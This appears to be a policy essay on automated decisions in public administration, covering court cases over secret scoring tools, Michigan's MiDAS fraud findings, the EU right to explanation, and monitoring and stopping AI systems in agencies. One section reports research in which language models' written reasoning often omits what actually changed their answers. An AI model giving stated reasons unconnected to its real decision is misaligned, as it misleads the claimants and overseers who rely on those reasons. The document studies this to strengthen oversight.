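Houston's school district rated teachers by comparing their pupils' progress on tests with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district. Officials aimed to get rid of at least 85% of the teachers with scores in the ineffective range.

The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let it go to trial only on its claim that teachers had no way to find errors in their scores. The union's expert could not reproduce the scores, despite seeing more of the code than any teacher could. The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate a wrong score, because that meant paying to rerun the whole district's scores and might change everyone else's.

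The judge reasoned that a school district that cannot explain its decisions without a company's secrets has to give up the policy, while the company can keep its secrets. He therefore did not order SAS to reveal anything. The district settled that October. It agreed to stop using the scores and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

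Eric Loomis lost a similar argument in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and his high COMPAS scores, and imposed terms totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because its formula was a trade secret, that he was judged by what other people had done, and that the score took account of his sex.

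In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He could check the 21 answers about his criminal history that went into his COMPAS risk score, such as his 12 arrests, and the trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, the court said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports must warn judges that the scoring method is secret, may be racially biased and has not been tested on Wisconsin's population.

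The Wisconsin court's reasoning is weak in two places. Loomis could check that the report recorded 12 arrests, but not how much they had affected his score. And a judge who has already passed sentence will nearly always say that the score made no difference. The two rulings are still easier to reconcile than they look, because Houston's own policy made a low score a ground for dismissing a teacher, while the Wisconsin court accepted that COMPAS had little or no effect on the sentence.

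### What Michigan's 93% measures

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud and, in many cases, to impose penalties with no human check. The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from an early review of some of its cases. Michigan Building Trades (2017) reported that the state reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965.

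The full review, finished in August 2017, gives better figures. It covered October 2013 to August 2015 and cases against 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates them by who made the finding:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
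|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These rates are the share of fraud findings that the agency itself later withdrew. They don't measure how often MiDAS mishandled a claim, since most claimants were never accused. A reversal also doesn't mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said most reversals involved people it had overpaid but who had not intended to cheat. They may have had to return the overpayment, but did not deserve a fraud penalty.

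The agency had often made much the same mistake as Robodebt by relying on averaged earnings. In May 2017, partway through the review of cases with some staff involvement, State of Michigan (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals were due to averaged quarterly wages. Investigators had handled those cases and still accepted the averages.

People appealed 4,955 of MiDAS's findings and accepted the other 62,784, so only about 7% of cases reached a judge. An overseer who judged MiDAS by its appeals would have missed tens of thousands of false accusations.

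### How long people waited for money

The agency began returning $20.8 million in 2017, after its own review. Claimants had sued in 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not allow them to seek damages for the violation of their due process rights until its 4–3 decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), this was the first time the court had held that people could claim money from the state on that ground. They can do so unless the constitution makes another branch of government responsible for enforcing the right, or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

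The state agreed to pay $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) said payments would go out by the end of March, more than ten years after the first people were accused.

Most people affected by Michigan's automatic unemployment fraud findings got nothing from the settlement. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports the agency's early estimate that more than 40,000 people were affected, but Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) puts the class at about 3,200. A 2019 ruling had applied a short filing deadline, so the settlement covered only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Legislators could prevent this by starting the filing period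 when the agency tells people about the error, since few claimants can discover a faulty program on their own.

Agencies should also refund the money they took before disputes over damages are settled. Michigan paid refunds years before compensation because the agency could work out from its own records what it had taken. Proving what a false accusation did to someone's health or credit takes longer, as Robodebt's claimants have also found.

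### Why procedure won and discrimination didn't

| Case | What decided it | Discrimination claim | Who brought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Due process | Lost | 16 participants, with the ACLU and private firms working for free |
| Arkansas | Defective notice of a new rule | None decided | Seven disabled people, with Legal Aid |
| Houston | Due process, then a settlement | Lost | A union with more than 6,100 members, and individual teachers |
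| Wisconsin | State won | No equal protection claim | One defendant |
| Michigan | Due process, then a settlement | None decided | Three named claimants and a class-action firm |

Claimants won four of the five cases, each time on procedural grounds. The Houston judge explained that an equal protection claim usually requires proof that officials discriminated on purpose or had no rational basis for treating people differently. He thought the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Figures showing that a tool flags one group more often therefore count for less in an American constitutional case than in news coverage. Statutes offer other routes, but Idaho's claimants sued under two disability laws and lost their broadest argument.

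Wisconsin's justices counted the tool's use of sex in its favour because it made the predictions more accurate. Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, so they did not have to decide whether accuracy was a good enough reason to use sex.

All the people who won their cases had support. In Idaho, the claimants' legal fees had reached $400,234 by March 2016, excluding work on the motions the judge was then deciding. Someone who lost $5,000 a year in care would have to recover 80 years of losses to cover those fees. The judge ordered the state to pay, under a law that lets people who win civil rights cases recover their costs. Without such a law, or a union or charity willing to take the risk, a right to sue is of little use to a disabled person whose care budget has been cut.

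### The European right to an explanation

European claimants can ask for an explanation without first showing that they have lost property. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a person in this position is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

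To meet this duty, a company has to give information about the individual case, including how different data might have changed the result, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. Handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. A customer would find "Your score would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years" much more useful than a formula.

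Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must instead show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation, according to the law firm Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*.

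This is a better answer than Wisconsin's, which let the method stay secret and gave the judge a warning about the tool. Idaho's was also good, because claimants could see the relevant pages under a confidentiality order. The Houston ruling gives an agency the strongest reason to settle what can be kept secret before signing a contract, because the agency may otherwise lose the use of the tool.

The European right applies to automated decisions, so its reach over written summaries is as uncertain as that of the SCHUFA ruling.

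### When a model writes the reasons

All these rulings assume that a disclosed reason has some connection with the result. In Idaho anyone could see that the woman's age had cost her $3,190.68. A general-purpose model will also give a reason if asked, usually a well-written one, but it generates that reason in the same way as any other text, so the reason may have no connection with the result.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

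Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found much lower rates in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), where they planted no hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, separately asked the reverse, and measured how often each model argued for the same yes-or-no answer to both questions. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

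These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a claim file is more like the first experiment than the second, because it is full of hints. If an earlier caseworker wrote "probably exaggerating" on page 2, the remark could influence a model, which could then write a refusal that mentions only missing reports. Newer models can have a similar fault. For example, those tested by Zhang and Coston mentioned a problem and then wrote code that ignored it.

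A judge can review a single decision letter in the same way whether an official or a model wrote it, by asking whether the stated reason is lawful and fits the evidence. Officials rationalise too, and courts don't read their minds. But a tribunal can also question an official and compare the answer with the official's other decisions, whereas asking a model to explain a decision a year later only produces more text.

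An office can test whether the model's stated reason affected its recommendation by changing the facts. If a draft refuses a claim because there is no recent specialist's report, staff can add one to a copy of the file and run the model on it 20 times. If the model now recommends approval nearly every time, the missing report probably mattered. If it still recommends refusal in 17 runs, the result depends mainly on something else, and the office shouldn't give the claimant that reason. The test also shows what would have changed the outcome, which is roughly the kind of explanation the European court wants.

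The same runs show how stable the model's answer is. If it recommends refusal in 13 of 20 runs on an unchanged file, the claimant's result depended partly on luck. Two caseworkers might also disagree about the file, but each would have a reason and could be held to it. An office largely avoids both problems if the caseworker decides and records a reason before seeing the model's draft.

Courts have hardly begun to deal with this. One of the closest rulings comes from Colombia, where a judge asked ChatGPT questions in a case about an autistic child's medical fees and quoted its answers in the judgment. In decision T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had already reached and justified the decision independently. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals in the US state of Georgia threw out a divorce-court order. The trial judge had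 signed a draft by one side's lawyer that relied on nonexistent cases, which the appeal judges suspected AI had produced. Neither ruling concerned a benefits office, but both suggest that a signed decision will be upheld only if the person who signed it had real reasons for it.

### One refusal letter, thirteen months later

Suppose an office refuses a man's disability claim. A model drafted the refusal letter, which says there is no evidence that he has difficulty walking, but page 41 of his file is a physiotherapist's report that he can't walk 50 metres. His appeal is heard more than a year later, after the caseworker has left and the supplier has retired the model.

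| What the office should store on the day | What the tribunal can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact pages sent to the model, in order | Whether page 41 reached it |
| The model version, its settings and the dated instructions | Whether the office had added a rule that isn't in the law |
| The summary and draft as the model wrote them | Whether the model left out the report |
| The caseworker's own reason, with the time | Whether a person decided before seeing the draft |
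| A log of documents opened and changes to the draft | Whether anyone read page 41 |
| The letter as sent, with the legal ground for refusal | What the man has to answer |

At 200 kilobytes a claim, records of 20,000 refusals would take up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Deciding how long to keep them is harder. The GOV.UK team stores conversations for twelve months, which would be too short for this appeal and far too short for a case like Michigan's. The office should keep the records for as long as anyone can still challenge the decision, and protect them as it does the claim file, since they contain the same medical details. The letter should also mention that a model helped to write it, or the man won't know to ask for the records.

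A tribunal that can look at the evidence afresh may not need the log to help this man, because it can read page 41 and award the benefit. The log matters for other claimants. If the software was cutting files off at page 40, others have lost benefits for the same reason, and most will never appeal. Once one appeal exposes such a fault, the office should search its records for everyone affected and reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

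If the office kept no records, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Loomis had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor. Under that rule, an agency would benefit from losing its records. The Houston teachers relied on a better precedent, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests, and the laboratory's samples had been destroyed before they could have them tested independently. The appeals court overturned the dismissals.

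A model's deleted output is a good deal like a destroyed sample, since running the file again may give a different answer. But it would be wrong to award benefits automatically whenever a log is missing, because some of those claimants won't qualify. A fair rule would distinguish between two situations:

- Where the office accuses someone of fraud or demands money back, it should have to prove its case, and the finding should fall if it cannot produce the records behind it.
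- Where someone is claiming a benefit, the tribunal should decide afresh and give the refusal no weight. The claimant still has to show that the conditions are met, but the office has to prove any claim that the model's output made no difference.

Legislators should put this in law, because courts won't necessarily require it on their own. The same law should include Idaho's requirement of a competent helper. A man who can't walk 50 metres may manage an appeal without help, but many of the people assessed by these systems can't read the letter.

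### What carries over

Any agency that takes something from a person owes that person specific reasons, a real chance to respond and a neutral decision-maker, whatever software it used. It also has to look for others harmed by the same error and refund them without waiting for them to appeal, because few people do.

An agency that uses a general-purpose model must save the input, instructions and output on the day of the decision. The model's stated reason may be untrue, so the agency should treat it as a draft and either test it by changing the facts in the input or replace it with the caseworker's own reason.

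Idaho could rerun its budget program on an old assessment, get the same figure and show which entry had lowered it. Nobody can do the same with a letter written by Claude or GPT, so if the office has not kept what the model wrote, a tribunal has no reliable way to recover it.

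## Monitoring after launch and stopping a system

A system can pass its tests and get worse later, so someone has to keep checking it and have the power to switch it off. Agencies have seldom acted quickly. In Sweden, Spain and New York, they kept systems running for years after outsiders had raised doubts about them.

### Who stopped three systems

Sweden pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. Its social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. In 2018 the ISF, the agency's independent supervisor, concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the analysis, but in 2020 its own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

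Lighthouse Reports (2024) spent three years asking the agency for documents, and the agency refused nearly every request. The newsroom eventually obtained the ISF's data on more than 6,000 people flagged in 2017. Working with a Swedish newspaper, it found that the model flagged too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without degrees, and that innocent people in these groups were more likely to be flagged than other innocent people. The data was seven years old by then, but the agency had released nothing newer.

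In June 2025, the privacy regulator, IMY, cited that article in its opening letter to the agency (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency withdrew the model that summer, during the inquiry. It said it had done so to check the model against the EU's AI Act, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In November, IMY closed the case without deciding whether the model had been legal, because the processing it had meant to examine was over (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

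Spain's police used a program called VeriPol to judge from the wording of a robbery report whether it was false. Words such as "lawyer" and "insurance" made a report more suspicious, and a mention of a bus made it less so. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) explains that the developers trained it on 1,122 reports, 52% of them false, but when the police ran 49,702 reports through it in 2019, they concluded that fewer than 5% were false. The police had advertised an accuracy of over 90%. In a 2017 pilot, complainants confessed to lying in 84% of the reports that VeriPol flagged as false, but officers who had seen the flag may have pressed harder for a confession.

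By 2022 the police were using VeriPol on only 3,762 reports a year. In late September 2024 researchers at the University of Valencia pointed out in a critical report that VeriPol analysed the officer's wording and not the complainant's. The police stopped using it on 21 October. The interior ministry said this was because the results were not valid in court.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions. By early April 2024, journalists had shown that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city kept it running. The city also added disclaimers, and in March 2025 it extended the chatbot to government services in general.

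The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave different answers to identical questions, and that writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the answer. The city's technology office disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations. A month later the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings, called the chatbot "functionally unusable". According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of the mayor's transition team had seen the journalists' work and suggested the cut. The chatbot was offline by 4 February 2026, with a notice on its page that the "beta test has ended".

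| System | Early outside warning | Stopped | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish fraud model | Supervisor's report, 2018 | Summer 2025 | A regulator's inquiry, prompted by journalists |
| VeriPol | Doubts about whether it worked, 2020 | October 2024 | The police themselves, weeks after academic criticism |
| MyCity chatbot | Journalists' tests, early 2024 | By February 2026 | A new mayor who wanted savings and had heard of the journalists' findings |

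No court stopped the systems in Sweden, New York or Amsterdam. Auditors found faults in Sweden and New York, but both agencies rejected the findings, and those two systems stopped only when someone with power over the agency took an interest. Amsterdam did better because it ended Smart Check based on the results of its own pilot.

### The federal deadline of 3 April 2026

US agencies had a year to apply the seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and described the responses of 15 in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

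| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Said they had complied | Labor, Veterans Affairs, NASA |
| Moved uses out of the high-impact category | Energy (two, including Microsoft's Copilot), Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Left gaps | State, whose list gave no appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Listed no high-impact uses, or no risk levels | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration; General Services Administration |
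| Sent no reply and published no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation |

Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed uses and retired or pulled back four others. Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. NASA's claim is weaker because its own list showed that the monitoring plan and independent review for its one high-impact use were both unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency still had a deployed high-impact use that did not meet every requirement.

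Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the safeguard entries. But ICE, its immigration enforcement arm, had relabelled a licence plate reader in operation since September 2025 as a pilot and deleted all of the reader's safeguard entries. The border agency downgraded an identity tool without giving a reason and erased the entries it had completed.

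ICE also retired two high-impact tools. Since 2019, the Hurricane Score had rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond, on a scale of 1 to 5. The other tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants and lasted about six months. The experts FedScoop interviewed could only guess why ICE dropped the Hurricane Score.

### When an agency grades itself

The deadline had some effect, since several agencies withdrew tools around that time. But relabelling a tool is much easier than testing it, and the agency itself decides whether the new label is right. In January, Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that the rule presumes to be high-impact (FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026)).

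Inspectors general, who audit a department from inside but independently of its managers, have since found problems that the agencies had not reported. The Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses of AI, but its inspector general found an unlisted pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

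Another inspector general reviewed five AI uses at the IRS and found no testing documents for four. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that staff said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. The IRS promised impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November, seven months after the deadline.

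The rule has also become easier to avoid. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). In October Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including its bans on particular uses (FedScoop, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, 2026). That same month, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department had not met even the administration's minimal standards.

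A rule that has agencies classify their own tools is still worth having, because it creates a public record that others can check. Three additions would strengthen it. An inspector general should re-examine a random sample of each agency's classifications every year; five cases were enough to expose the gap at the IRS. An agency that downgrades a tool should have to publish its reasons and keep the old entries. If an agency misses a deadline, an outside body should be able to suspend the tool.

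### What can change after launch

With a general-purpose model, an agency has to watch the supplier and its own staff as well as changes in the population.

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that customers don't always know when a supplier updates its model. Even an agency that uses a fixed version should start testing the replacement as soon as the supplier announces a retirement date. It also needs a way to work without the supplier, because the Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed that access can end for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

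Staff will find new uses for the model. Kellogg and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report them, which will probably work better than threats. An agency can also read 50 randomly chosen sessions a month and compare them with its list of approved tasks. If 5% of sessions involve an unlisted task, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one such session.

An error can also affect many agencies at once. Suppose 300 county offices buy the same summarising tool, each handles 100 claims a month, and the tool drops the last page of certain scanned letters, which affects one claim in 200. Each office gets a bad summary about once every two months and would probably attribute it to chance, but together the offices get 150 a month. A fault in Allegheny County's tool affected only that county, whereas somebody has to collect reports from all 300 offices to see the pattern here.

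### Monitoring capabilities instead of tasks

Kellogg and colleagues, who write about hospitals, propose organising the checks around a model's abilities, such as summarising, translating or classifying. They reason that many tasks rely on the same ability, so a weakness in it will appear in all of them. Checking hundreds of tasks separately is impractical, and each one may produce too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern.

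In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up appointments and draft discharge instructions. The model occasionally omits something in each task. When the hospital combines the reports of these omissions, it finds that they happen when the input is too long, and it fixes all three tasks by shortening the input.

Combining error counts across tasks can reveal a problem that is easy to miss in any single task. Suppose an agency checks 200 outputs a month from each of three tasks and normally finds errors in 2%, or four per task. One month it finds seven in each. Chance alone would produce seven or more errors in a single task about 11% of the time, so a manager who sees only that task could reasonably ignore the increase. But chance would produce 21 or more errors in the combined 600 outputs only about 1% of the time.

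Combining results can also hide a problem. If one task had 12 errors and two others had their usual four each, the total would be 20, which looks less alarming than 12 errors on a single task. An agency should look at both the combined total and the figures for each task.

The proposal has not been tested in a trial, and the hospital is an invented example. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities, that a fix for one task may not work for another, and that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring. A benefits office should treat claim summaries as a very high-risk use. To reduce the work, Kellogg and colleagues suggest having a second model screen all the output and people review what it flags. People also have to check some of the output it passes, because the second model may miss the same problems as the first.

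They also want institutions to log model use in a standard way, so that the institutions can compare errors without sharing patients' data. The 300 counties need a similar logging standard.

### A monitoring routine

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI tool to summarise 2,000 disability claims a month, and the office's tests found that 2% of the summaries left out decisive evidence. The office could monitor the tool in two ways.

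*Fixed test cases.* The office keeps 150 of the closed files from its original test, for which specialists have already listed the important evidence. It runs each file five times whenever the supplier or the office changes anything, and does the same every month in case the supplier made an unannounced change. It compares each file's results with the previous ones. If the results changed for 20 files but the update made no real difference overall, about ten should be better and ten worse. Fifteen or more would be worse by chance only about 2% of the time.

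Specialists read the whole file for a random sample of live cases and check the summary against it. User feedback can't replace this review, as New York's experience shows. The auditors pointed out that 50 of the 70 people who rated the chatbot in July and August 2025, or 71%, were unhappy. The city replied that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly what you get by dividing those 50 by the 2,200 questions asked. Neither number is an error rate, since few users rate answers and many can't tell when an answer is wrong. The city also claimed over 95% accuracy, but the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August when they counted every question asked.

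To notice a rise in the error rate from *a* to *b*, the office needs a sample of about

*n* = ((1.64 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)) + 0.84 × √(*b*(1 − *b*))) / (*b* − *a*))²

For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives a sample size of about 390. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with roughly a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. The next table shows the results for other sample sizes.

| Files checked | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of noticing 4% |
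|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 200 | 8 | 5% | 55% |
| 400 | 13 | 6% | 81% |
| 800 | 23 | 6% | 96% |

These figures apply only if the office already knows its normal rate well. If it has to compare one month's sample with another's, it needs about 890 files in each.

Checking 400 files a month at 45 minutes each takes 300 hours, or about two full-time staff. Many agencies will struggle to find those staff. An Agriculture Department official said in October that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The office could spread the 400 checks over three months, but if the share of faulty summaries rose to 4%, 40 more claimants would receive one each month, so about 120 people would be affected before the office was likely to notice.

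The office should decide in advance what each result will lead to:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| At least 15 of 20 changed test files got worse | Keep the old version, or pause if it is no longer available |
| 13 to 19 errors in 400 live files | Caseworkers read the whole file before any refusal, and specialists check 400 more within two weeks |
| 20 or more errors in 400 | Pause the summaries that day |
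| A refusal based on an invented fact | Pause that day and search for similar cases |
| The sample is two weeks overdue | Pause until somebody has checked it |

If the true error rate were 2%, fewer than one in 1,000 samples would contain 20 errors by chance, so the office can pause the system without a second opinion. The last row probably matters most, because the agencies that missed the April deadline show how easily a system can keep running with its checks unfinished. Someone other than the person who runs the tool should order the pause, since the official in charge of Sweden's model was also defending it.

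### What a stop order should require

Stopping a system returns people to the process it replaced, which may be worse. Suppose the summaries now miss decisive evidence in 4% of claims, but caseworkers without them miss it in 6%. Going back would raise the number of affected claims from 80 a month to 120. The office should still find out why the summaries' error rate doubled, because the errors may keep increasing or mostly affect one group. It could keep the summaries in limited use while it investigates, with caseworkers reading the full file before refusing a claim and using the summaries only for approvals.

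The office may also no longer have enough staff to run the old process. If it had cut its review staff by 32%, to match the time saved in the Home Office pilots, the remaining staff could review only 1,360 of 2,000 monthly claims once the system was stopped, and 640 more people would join the queue each month. Kellogg and colleagues add that a model is harder to switch off once staff have lost their skills, which is another reason for staff to decide some cases without AI.

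This is a reason to plan for a stop before launch, and a poor excuse for leaving a harmful system on. A stop order should require the agency to:

- name what will replace the system that day, which could be an earlier version, a narrower use or extra staff;
- measure the replacement's errors in the same way;
- keep all the records, find the people the system harmed and reopen their cases;
- cooperate with any investigation until it reaches a finding;
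- publish the reason for the stop, and the conditions and deadline for either restarting the system or ending it for good.

Sweden met part of this. The agency now gets data on parents' absences directly from employers and expects it to be fairly accurate. This seems a better way to check a claim than predicting who will cheat. But the regulator closed its inquiry once the model was no longer in use, so parents whose payments had been delayed never learned whether the agency had broken the law, and any other agency with a similar model has no ruling to follow.

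### What carries over

Before launching a system, whether a fraud score or a chatbot, an agency should decide which results will make it pause the system and give the authority to pause it to someone who doesn't run it. The agency should also keep the old process in working order and treat a missed check as a failed one.

With a general-purpose model, the agency has to rerun its test cases after every change by the supplier or its own staff, look for unreported uses, and combine its records of errors from different tasks. It also has to share its findings with other agencies that use the same model.

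Försäkringskassan could stop using its model by withdrawing one risk profile. If an agency's staff use Claude or Gemini for dozens of tasks, switching off the model would stop the harmless tasks too, so the agency needs to be able to shut down each use separately.
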